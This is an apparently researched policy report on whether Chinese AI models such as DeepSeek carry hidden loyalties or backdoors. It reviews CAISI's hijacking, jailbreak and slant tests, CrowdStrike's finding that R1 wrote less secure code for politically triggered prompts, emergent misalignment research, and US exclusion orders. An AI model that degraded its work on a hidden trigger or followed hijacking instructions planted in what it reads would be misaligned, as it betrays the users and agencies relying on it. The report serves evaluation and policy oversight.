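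Because we may never be certain that a model has no backdoor or hidden loyalty, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what it can do and monitoring it while it works. For a system that ranks images, analysts could search a random sample of the images it ranked low.

An official could still sign a certificate for the ranking system if analysts keep searching the imagery themselves and use the ranking only to decide where to look first. No audit available in 2026 could support a certificate if commanders plan to strike what the system ranks highly and ignore the rest. They might have reasons to go ahead in a war, but the commander taking the risk would then need to sign a written acceptance of it instead.

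## What tests of Chinese models have found

Published tests show that several Chinese models lean towards the Chinese government's positions, and that some of this slant is in the weights. Nobody has shown that any of them has a hidden loyalty. The closest candidate is DeepSeek's R1, which the security company CrowdStrike found wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned groups Beijing dislikes, but the evidence that anyone intended this is weak.

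### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI published its results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the evaluation measured ability and cost, but three tests are relevant to whether the models can be trusted.

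One CAISI test looked for Chinese state narratives by asking the models, in English and Chinese, 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The score is the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. For example, if the graders listed four talking points for a question about Taiwan and an answer agreed with one, that answer would score 25%.

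Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it.

The jailbreaking figures here come from NIST's summary. The other figures come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and from Daily Security Review.

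| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| State narratives, English | 5% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
| State narratives, Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
| Hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (the leading model) |
| Model answers malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading narratives as American models, but the results for DeepSeek V3.1 suggest that the gap depends heavily on language. V3.1's rate was about double the American rate in English and at least four times as high in Chinese. An agency that works only in English would see a milder slant than the fourfold figure suggests.

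CAISI's comparison also depends on which American models it chose, and all four came from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) notes that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which other tests had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. The narrative test also looked only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it couldn't have found a slant towards Washington.

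The evaluation had an openly political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This purpose is a reason to check the numbers but not to dismiss them. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

### What CAISI has tested since

CAISI next examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and reported in December 2025 that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the question set since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

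CAISI's 2026 assessments of Chinese models report no test for state narratives. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and found the model cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). That is some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI publishes only unflattering results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered ability, hijacking and refusals. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the model's hacking ability and whether it would refuse to help with hacking. An official considering any of these three models would need another way to measure its slant.

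### Censorship, weak resistance and data sent to China

Press accounts tend to merge several complaints about DeepSeek into one. For example, VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* lists an exposed company database, flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, a jailbreaking test, CAISI's hijacking result and CrowdStrike's code study in a single sentence. Censorship in the weights, weak resistance to attack and data held in China are separate problems, and only censorship is relevant to loyalty.

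At least some of the censorship is in the models' weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so filters on the company's servers couldn't have caused the slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues that found R1's censorship appeared in several languages and carried over to the smaller models trained on R1's answers.

Censorship in DeepSeek's models seems to have increased over time. V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time in December 2024, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). The first R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, did so 30% of the time. The later R1-0528 often gave short, evasive replies that read like statements from party officials.

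*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects to several models, and R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models. The copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. The two copies may have been different versions or had different standing instructions. Test results for one copy of R1 may therefore not apply to the copy an agency will use.

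The most careful academic test is a matched comparison, like the one the transport ministry made with port operators. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also reacted more to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, and they were more likely to refuse help with mobilisation even when it was peaceful and supported the government.

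Refusing to help organise a pro-government rally looks more like censorship than support for the government, since a model that simply took its side would presumably help. This fits research finding that Chinese censors often leave criticism online but remove material that could bring people together. Overall refusal rates in the study were not very informative, because the gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models Liu and colleagues included.

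This censorship meets much of the definition of a hidden loyalty. Someone probably trained it in on purpose, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and it serves an identifiable principal. But the rules are public, and anyone can see the behaviour by asking about Tiananmen Square. It therefore belongs in the lowest of Banerjee and Aarne's grades, systematic ideological bias. A foreign ministry should still avoid using such a model for briefings on Taiwan.

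Weak resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks helps any attacker, so it is not a loyalty to a particular party. Not every Chinese model has this weakness. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, though the model resisted CAISI's custom attacks less well than the leading American models did. It refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in a set of ten tasks that asked for help building working exploits and didn't sound malicious. In these tests, CAISI ran the American models with their public filters and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. This fairly compares what an agency would get by default, but the agency could add its own filters.

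Sending users' data to China is a form of leakage. DeepSeek said in its early 2025 privacy policy that it stores users' data on servers in China. This applies to its app and hosted service, but not to copies of the weights that governments run themselves. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that Beijing had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally. This denial leaves open what Chinese law allows the state to demand.

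### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

The code study is harder to classify because it describes behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested the full R1, with 671 billion weights, outside DeepSeek's own service.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. In the system prompt they told the model whom it was coding for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system, and sometimes added a phrase such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned. None of this affected the task itself. They used 121 versions of the prompt and repeated every request five times:

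50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers per model

Another language model then scored each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at picking out vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when given no added description, and in 27.2% when it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra flawed answer in every 12. Prompts that mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, also produced significantly worse code.

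In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike had removed every outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike also tested two Western models, which it doesn't name, but it reports their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without the political phrases. If those models also wrote worse code for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", the result would be weak evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

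CrowdStrike sells security services, so it benefits from a finding that AI coding tools are dangerous, and its article ends with an invitation to try its products. But its conclusions are more restrained than many of the headlines. The company says it lacks the information to explain the result and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code.

### Why R1's code got worse

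#### Deliberate planting

If DeepSeek had planted this behaviour for Beijing, it would be a narrow hidden loyalty, triggered by mention of a political group, that gives Beijing's opponents weaker software. The modest size of the effect doesn't rule this out, since an attacker might want flaws rare enough to pass for ordinary errors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, took the study as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD 2025). But CrowdStrike didn't look for spying, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone exploited the flaws.

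Other details also make deliberate planting less likely. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a Tibetan institution, R1 left secret values in the code, an obvious mistake, and the code was invalid and wouldn't have run. A saboteur would also want Falun Gong to keep using the model, and refusing nearly half of its requests would drive it away. In earlier results that CrowdStrike released in September, code for the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Many developers train their models to be wary of that group, so hostility to Beijing's particular enemies can't be the whole explanation.

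#### A side effect of censorship training

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training R1 to avoid certain subjects may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may have affected its code. Researchers call the general effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such effects can depend on context. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The models looked fine in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when the system prompt mentioned coding, and the effect grew with the share of insecure code. This happened with DeepSeek's V3.1 and two OpenAI models, though nobody had tried to plant a trigger. The experiment doesn't show that political censorship leads to insecure code.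 Showing that would require training a model to refuse political subjects, with no other change, and then measuring how secure its code is.

There may also be a simpler side effect, in which a model that is close to refusing a task does it poorly when it goes ahead. R1's written reasoning sometimes included the statement that helping Falun Gong "might be against policies".

#### Chance

Each version of the prompt got only 250 answers (50 × 5), so 27.2% means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Among 120 versions compared with the baseline, one or two would look that bad even if the phrases had no effect.

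*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) also found differences in the security of code that an American model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for users of different backgrounds. The number of security flaws ranged from 34 to 71 per type of user, compared with 48 when the prompt gave no background. The highest count was 48% above that baseline, a larger relative gap than CrowdStrike's, but the researchers saw no systematic pattern.

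Chance explains the whole study less well than that one figure, because it wouldn't produce poor results for several groups that Beijing dislikes, or a refusal rate of 45%. CrowdStrike also found a similar pattern, often stronger, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The rates for all 121 versions would help settle the question, but CrowdStrike didn't publish them.

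*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the effect. It tried two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 282 samples from a standard set of coding problems and found no noticeable difference. A program checked the code against fixed rules, so the result can't be due to a language model judge reacting to the word "Uyghurs" instead of the code. But with 282 answers per phrase, a test would have only about a 64% chance of detecting an 8-point gap, so one failure is mild evidence against the effect.

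The behaviour seems most likely to be a side effect of censorship training, though the true effect on code may be smaller than 8 points. If it is a side effect, R1 has no hidden loyalty of this kind, because nobody intended the behaviour, but a Taiwanese ministry could still be harmed by receiving weaker code. DeepSeek could do the most to settle the question by releasing its fine-tuning data, but it hadn't publicly responded when Tom's Hardware covered the September results.

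### Whether American models are slanted too

The American models in CAISI's test repeated few of Beijing's talking points, as expected of models from American companies. A fair comparison would also include questions to all the models about subjects on which the US government favors a particular account.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as the statement that Chinese troops violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. It compared how often each model complied with requests involving these claims and with requests involving harmless claims. Ten of the models complied at similar rates, with drops of less than 10 points on the claims critical of China. Censorship accounted for part of the low scores of two Chinese developers' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving criticism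 of China (83%) than with those involving harmless claims (70%).

The researchers attribute the gap to Claude's general caution about politics and see no China-specific filter. They are probably right, but an official in Beijing could reasonably call the gap a slant. Testing Claude on fifty equally well-founded claims critical of the United States would show whether it is as willing to help with those.

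Surveys of values show a broader slant in both Chinese and American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on morals and values, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in each country. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a small difference. Probably no one planted American values in the Chinese models. The usual explanation is that much of the training text is in English.

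American models also differ from one another in outlook. In *Hawkish AI?*, the think tank CSIS tested seven models, five of them American, on foreign-policy decisions such as escalating a crisis or joining an alliance, and found notable differences between them. The choice of comparison model therefore affects how slanted DeepSeek looks, as *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also warns.

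For a ministry in Brasília, neither Chinese nor American models are a neutral baseline. It could test every model it is considering on matched sets of true but unwelcome claims about China, the United States and Brazil. A model that handles criticism of two governments normally but avoids criticism of the third would stand out, whichever country it came from.

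## Excluding models by country of origin

Governments began banning DeepSeek well before researchers published those results. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and several American states acted within about two weeks of the app becoming popular in late January 2025. CAISI didn't publish its evaluation until the end of September. In 2026 the United States extended its restrictions to all civilian agencies. Its published reasons are mostly about where users' data goes, with very little about what the models might have learned to do.

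### Why a government might skip the test

Suppose a Chinese model would save a ministry $2 million a year compared with the next best option, and that a hidden loyalty in it would do $100 million of damage a year on average. Using the model makes sense only if the chance of a loyalty is below

2 ÷ 100 = 2%

The ministry could order the weak audit described earlier, which catches 30% of hidden loyalties and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If an official initially sees a 20% chance that the model has a hidden loyalty, a clean result lowers that only to about 16%, so the ministry should refuse the model whatever the audit finds. A clean result would change the decision only if the official's initial estimate were between 2% and about 2.7%.

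The same audit is more useful on a supplier the official is inclined to trust. If the official starts with a 1% suspicion, an alarm raises it to nearly 6%, which is enough to stop the purchase. If good auditors are scarce, a government should probably send them to the vendors it expects to keep.

All of this depends on the starting suspicion, and a country's laws are a reasonable basis for one. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even honest staff at a Chinese developer could receive an order that they can't refuse or disclose. But an official can't tell from a model's origin whether anyone has given such an order. An official who sets the suspicion at 20% because of a general dislike of China will get the same answer from the formula as one who sets it at 20% after reading the intelligence.

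A ban is also easier to carry out than an examination of a model's weights. A purchasing officer with no technical training can check a supplier's name, and a small agency can't hire people to examine weights.

### Kaspersky and Huawei

The American approach dates from a dispute about antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Like any antivirus, the program could read nearly every file on a computer and send suspicious ones to the company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit the program's access with or without Kaspersky's help.

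Kaspersky denied working with any government and offered its source code for outside review, but Congress wrote a ban into law. The company sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against it. The court treated the ban as a precaution rather than a punishment, so the government didn't have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

A code review wouldn't have shown that the antivirus software was safe to keep using, because antivirus companies update their programs constantly and a review of one version doesn't cover the next. Agencies have the same problem with a hosted AI model, which its provider can change after a review.

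Huawei lost its American government business through a 2018 law, Section 889, which bars agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei and four other Chinese companies and from contracting with firms that use that equipment. Lawyers at Covington compared officials' worries about DeepSeek to those behind the Huawei rule in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Federal purchasing rules now put the Section 889 ban, the TikTok ban and the exclusion orders discussed below in the same part, according to the Treasury Department's *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 40*.

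Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions, not the Banbury examiners' findings. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and the NCSC no longer felt confident that it could assess equipment built with replacements, even though the inspection regime had coped with years of poor engineering.

Australia had already excluded Huawei from 5G in 2018 without naming the company. Its guidance told phone companies to avoid suppliers likely to receive directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law. This wording addresses the actual concern and would cover a supplier from any country if it were likely to receive such directions.

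### How the 2018 exclusion law works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It set up a standing procedure so that Congress wouldn't need a new law for each supplier:

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, investigates a supplier and recommends action.
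2. The council notifies the company, which normally has 30 days to reply.
3. The secretary of homeland security decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for military systems and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or decline it.
4. The government publishes any resulting order but keeps the recommendation private.
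5. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* explains that the council considers the risks of surveillance, denial, disruption and manipulation. Training a model to serve someone other than its user would plausibly count as manipulation, so the law could support excluding a model for a hidden loyalty. The law also isn't limited to foreign companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit has backed the Pentagon's use of it against Anthropic.

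The government made little use of the procedure for years. The first order took effect in July 2025 and barred Acronis, a Swiss backup and security company, from intelligence agencies' contracts. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the order has no end date.

### The order against DeepSeek

Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026, according to the copy DHS published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June.

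According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), which quotes the order, agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

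The removal duty is broader than the purchasing ban. Read literally, the order doesn't stop an agency from buying another company's product built on DeepSeek, but it does require the agency to remove it at once. Contract rules close most of that gap. Contractors whose agreements include the standard clause on exclusion orders can't supply such products or use them in the work. They must also make a reasonable inquiry, which extends to their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days.

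The order covers civilian departments such as Treasury, State and Justice, but not their national security systems or the separate systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), those orders give no reasons, and the civilian order is broader because it also covers products built on DeepSeek. It seems odd that the rule for Treasury's office computers is broader than the rule for military ones, though the Pentagon may have other ways to keep such products out.

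An agency can ask DHS for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the request must include the product, the reason, and the steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. Acceptable reasons include harm to a critical function and the national interest. CISA, which is part of DHS, decides in writing.

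Agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply for an exception. Counting from 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but if a contractor learned in October that its product was covered, its customer may no longer have been able to apply.

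Mullin also encouraged agencies, until they finish removing the products, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more activity, control the movement of data and flag anything unusual. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that. The order was still in force on 4 December 2026, when *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described supply-chain law as an increasingly important tool for Washington.

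### The reasons DHS gave

DHS's case is mainly about surveillance. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek's hosted service collects personal information when someone opens an account and may track the user's device. Officials and contractors might type in sensitive material, which China could combine with public data to gain useful intelligence about American people and programmes.

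Only one sentence concerns the models themselves. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes it: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS supports this with research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in the app aren't evidence about the model's weights.

"Malware" also isn't a good description of a hidden loyalty. Some file formats for weights can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, and security software can scan for it, but a trained disposition has no separate code to find. DHS could have cited CrowdStrike's study of the code R1 writes, but press accounts of the order don't mention that study or any similar evidence.

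MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that DHS warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. That warning would be the closest the order comes to concern about loyalty, but it is doubtful that the order contains it, because the accounts that quote the text at greatest length don't include it.

The interim precautions are also consistent with a concern about data leaks, since watching network traffic can catch data leaving an agency. If DHS had been worried about planted behaviour, it would also have told agencies to check what DeepSeek's models had already produced for them, such as code still in use or summaries that fed into a decision. Any flaws a compromised model had written into code would remain after the model was removed.

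### The app, the hosted service and the weights

A rule against "using DeepSeek" can mean several things, with different effects on secrecy and on hidden loyalties.

| How an agency gets the model | Where officials' text goes | Can DeepSeek change the model later? | Would blocking DeepSeek's web addresses stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's servers in China | Yes | Yes |
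| A copy hosted by an American cloud company | The cloud company's servers | No | No |
| Weights on the agency's own machines | It stays in the agency | No | No |

Any behaviour that someone planted before release is present in DeepSeek's app, in an American-hosted copy of the model and in weights on a machine with no internet connection. DHS's surveillance argument is strong for the app, weak for the American-hosted copy and almost irrelevant to the offline weights. The order covers all three because it applies to DeepSeek's products in general. A government worried only about data could have banned the app and allowed the weights. Worry about hidden loyalties is a reason to ban the weights too, but a government that does so should be able to explain why it suspects them.

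Most early American restrictions concerned access to DeepSeek's service. In March 2025 the Commerce Department told staff by email not to download or open any app or website tied to DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. The Department of Agriculture blocked DeepSeek with Microsoft security software. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that Transportation Department staff at first had some trouble blocking all of the service's addresses. Blocking access to the service does not affect a contractor's product that runs DeepSeek's R1 model in an American data centre.

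### Where governments have restricted DeepSeek

| Government | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon network agency | 28 January 2025 | Began blocking access |
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Digital ministry told government bodies not to use it |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Governor banned it on state devices |
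| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Home affairs department ordered its removal from government systems |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access on their computers |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Governor banned it on state devices and networks |
| US Commerce Department | March 2025 | Told staff not to use it on government devices |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful |
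| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Government banned its products in state administration |
| US Congress | December 2025 | Restricted it on intelligence agencies' systems |
| US civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Exclusion and removal order |

Some of these measures ban DeepSeek on government devices, and others enforce privacy law. Italy's order came from its privacy regulator and applied to the service for everyone in the country, although PYMNTS, citing a Wall Street Journal report, lists Italy among the countries that banned DeepSeek on government devices. Germany's case was also about privacy law. South Korea did both. Its ministries blocked the service on their own computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and its privacy regulator then suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. A privacy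 regulator can withdraw its objection once the company changes how it handles data, but such changes wouldn't address a concern about what the weights contain.

Virginia's governor came closer to judging the software itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that his order cited possible access by the Chinese government and studies that had found security flaws such as unencrypted data transmission. These flaws, too, were mostly in the product around the model.

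BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* notes that the restriction Congress passed in December 2025 covers intelligence systems. The civilian order of 2026 therefore filled a gap that separate departments had been handling with their own blocks. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, had already been introduced in June 2025. It would have created a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a method for removing systems from it, which would give companies some reason to open their records.

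### Products built on DeepSeek

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is the most ambitious part of the civilian order and the hardest to apply. Published accounts of the order don't quote a definition. The readings below rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, and a court or CISA might read them differently.

| Product | Covered? | Could the agency tell? |
|---|---|---|
| An American chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's service | Yes | Yes, from network traffic |
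| An American chatbot that runs R1 in an American data centre | Yes | Only if the vendor discloses it or the chatbot gives itself away |
| A model that an American company made by fine-tuning R1 | Probably | Often, by comparing weights |
| An American model that learned from R1's answers | Arguable | Rarely |
| A program whose author used R1 to write part of the code | Arguable | Almost never |
| A model trained on web pages that happen to include R1's answers | Probably not | No |

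In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a real example of the fine-tuned kind, R1 1776. Perplexity had trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided, including questions about Tiananmen Square. Because its weights started out as DeepSeek's, a civilian agency would probably have to remove it. That may be the right result, since the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest that training a model to correct visible censorship wouldn't necessarily remove a narrow backdoor.

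The argument for removing a product gets weaker the further the product is from DeepSeek's weights. An American model trained on R1's answers could pick up a visible bias but, given what Cloud and colleagues found, probably not a hidden one. An attacker also seems unlikely to pass on a precise trigger this way, because ordinary questions wouldn't set it off, so R1's answers wouldn't contain the triggered behaviour.

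Enforcement depends on suppliers disclosing which models they use. A contractor who buys a writing tool from a company that rents a model from someone else may not know which model it is. "Reasonable inquiry" then means emailing the supplier and keeping the reply. Technical checks can help if the agency has the model's weights, because the weights of a fine-tuned copy usually stay numerically close to the original's. An agency that can only chat with the model has little evidence of its origin, since a model may name DeepSeek as its developer just because it was trained on a lot of DeepSeek's text.

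The order leaves a much larger gap because DHS named no Chinese developer other than DeepSeek. CyberScoop notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen have also worried US security officials. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen without breaching the order, though Alibaba's legal position in China is the same. Qwen is also a common base for other developers' models. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its regional language model on it. A rule against Chinese weights would therefore exclude a friendly government's product, while the present rule allows it without scrutiny.

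### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. The method was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of requests. Bot Mutiny reports that the agencies put the total at billions of text fragments over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

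The advisory strengthens the argument that these companies operate with Beijing's knowledge, which is relevant to how suspicious an official should be at the outset. But it isn't evidence of a hidden loyalty. The companies allegedly trained their models on American models' answers, and a company that copies a rival to save money has an ordinary commercial motive. If anything, the copying would make the Chinese models behave more like American ones.

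The advisory also makes the civilian order look incomplete. Three agencies, one of them part of DHS, linked six companies to the same conduct, but only one of the six is on the civilian exclusion list. DHS signed the order before the advisory came out, and the order doesn't cite it, so DHS may still exclude the other five. The council doesn't publish its recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether it has considered them.

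### What the ban achieves, and its cost

The order is most useful against the simplest danger, an official pasting a sensitive document into a service whose servers are in China. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 after finding that some employees had used it, FedScoop reports. The order also removes one way Beijing could change a model after an agency had approved it, since DeepSeek controls its hosted version and a Chinese company would struggle to resist a government demand.

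Excluding models by country of origin does less against planted loyalties. It removes one developer that a foreign state could compel openly, but that state could still recruit an engineer at an American company, steal an employee's login or plant text on the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, in which Chinese officers corrupt an American coding model, would unfold the same way if DeepSeek were banned. A total ban on Chinese models would leave that kind of attack as China's only route into American agencies' AI, though a harder and riskier one.

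Excluding models by country of origin seems to place little immediate burden on agencies. FedScoop found one attempt to reach DeepSeek at the Department of Agriculture between January and June 2025. Treasury officials didn't need a special ban, because the department's existing supply-chain rules would have kept it out. Contractors have more work to do, since each has to trace the models inside its own software and its subcontractors' software. A large defence company has staff for this, but a ten-person firm that sells a scheduling tool to one department may not.

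The government also gives up a cheap model, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most of the benchmarks it compared. An agency that replaces R1 with a hosted American model probably lowers its risk of a foreign loyalty, but its experts can no longer inspect the model's weights and can only test how it responds to prompts. American open-weight models avoid this problem where they are good enough for the work.

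Excluding models can also make it harder to study them. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so on a plain reading of the order it would need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the need for such exceptions was already complicating efforts to pass a ban. If testing stopped, the government would lose the evidence it needs for the annual review.

### Objections from critics and from Beijing

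Some of DHS's concerns also apply to American products. CyberScoop observes that every major AI model takes prompts, so any of them could receive sensitive material, and that concerns about privacy and mass data collection aren't specific to China. American companies must also obey their government's legal demands for data. This is tolerable for an American agency because the demands come from its own government, but a Kenyan ministry that applied DHS's reasoning would have to consider excluding OpenAI as well as DeepSeek.

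Commercial interest is another reason for doubt. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning models produced in China, which would remove some of its cheapest competitors. The DeepSeek order also came amid a run of measures against Chinese technology. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, lists bans on new Chinese drones and routers and a planned vote to stop Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. DHS's concerns could still be true, but a ban with thin published evidence will look to many people like trade policy. The Pentagon's order invites that reading even more because it came with no published reasons.

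The Chinese government has made the same complaint. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks*. Her complaint had some merit, since DHS showed that data could reach the Chinese state but not that any had.

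China takes a similar approach to foreign technology, often with less explanation. It barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron after a security review whose findings it didn't publish in detail. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. The accusation resembled the one American officials make about Chinese models, and the regulator published no technical proof.

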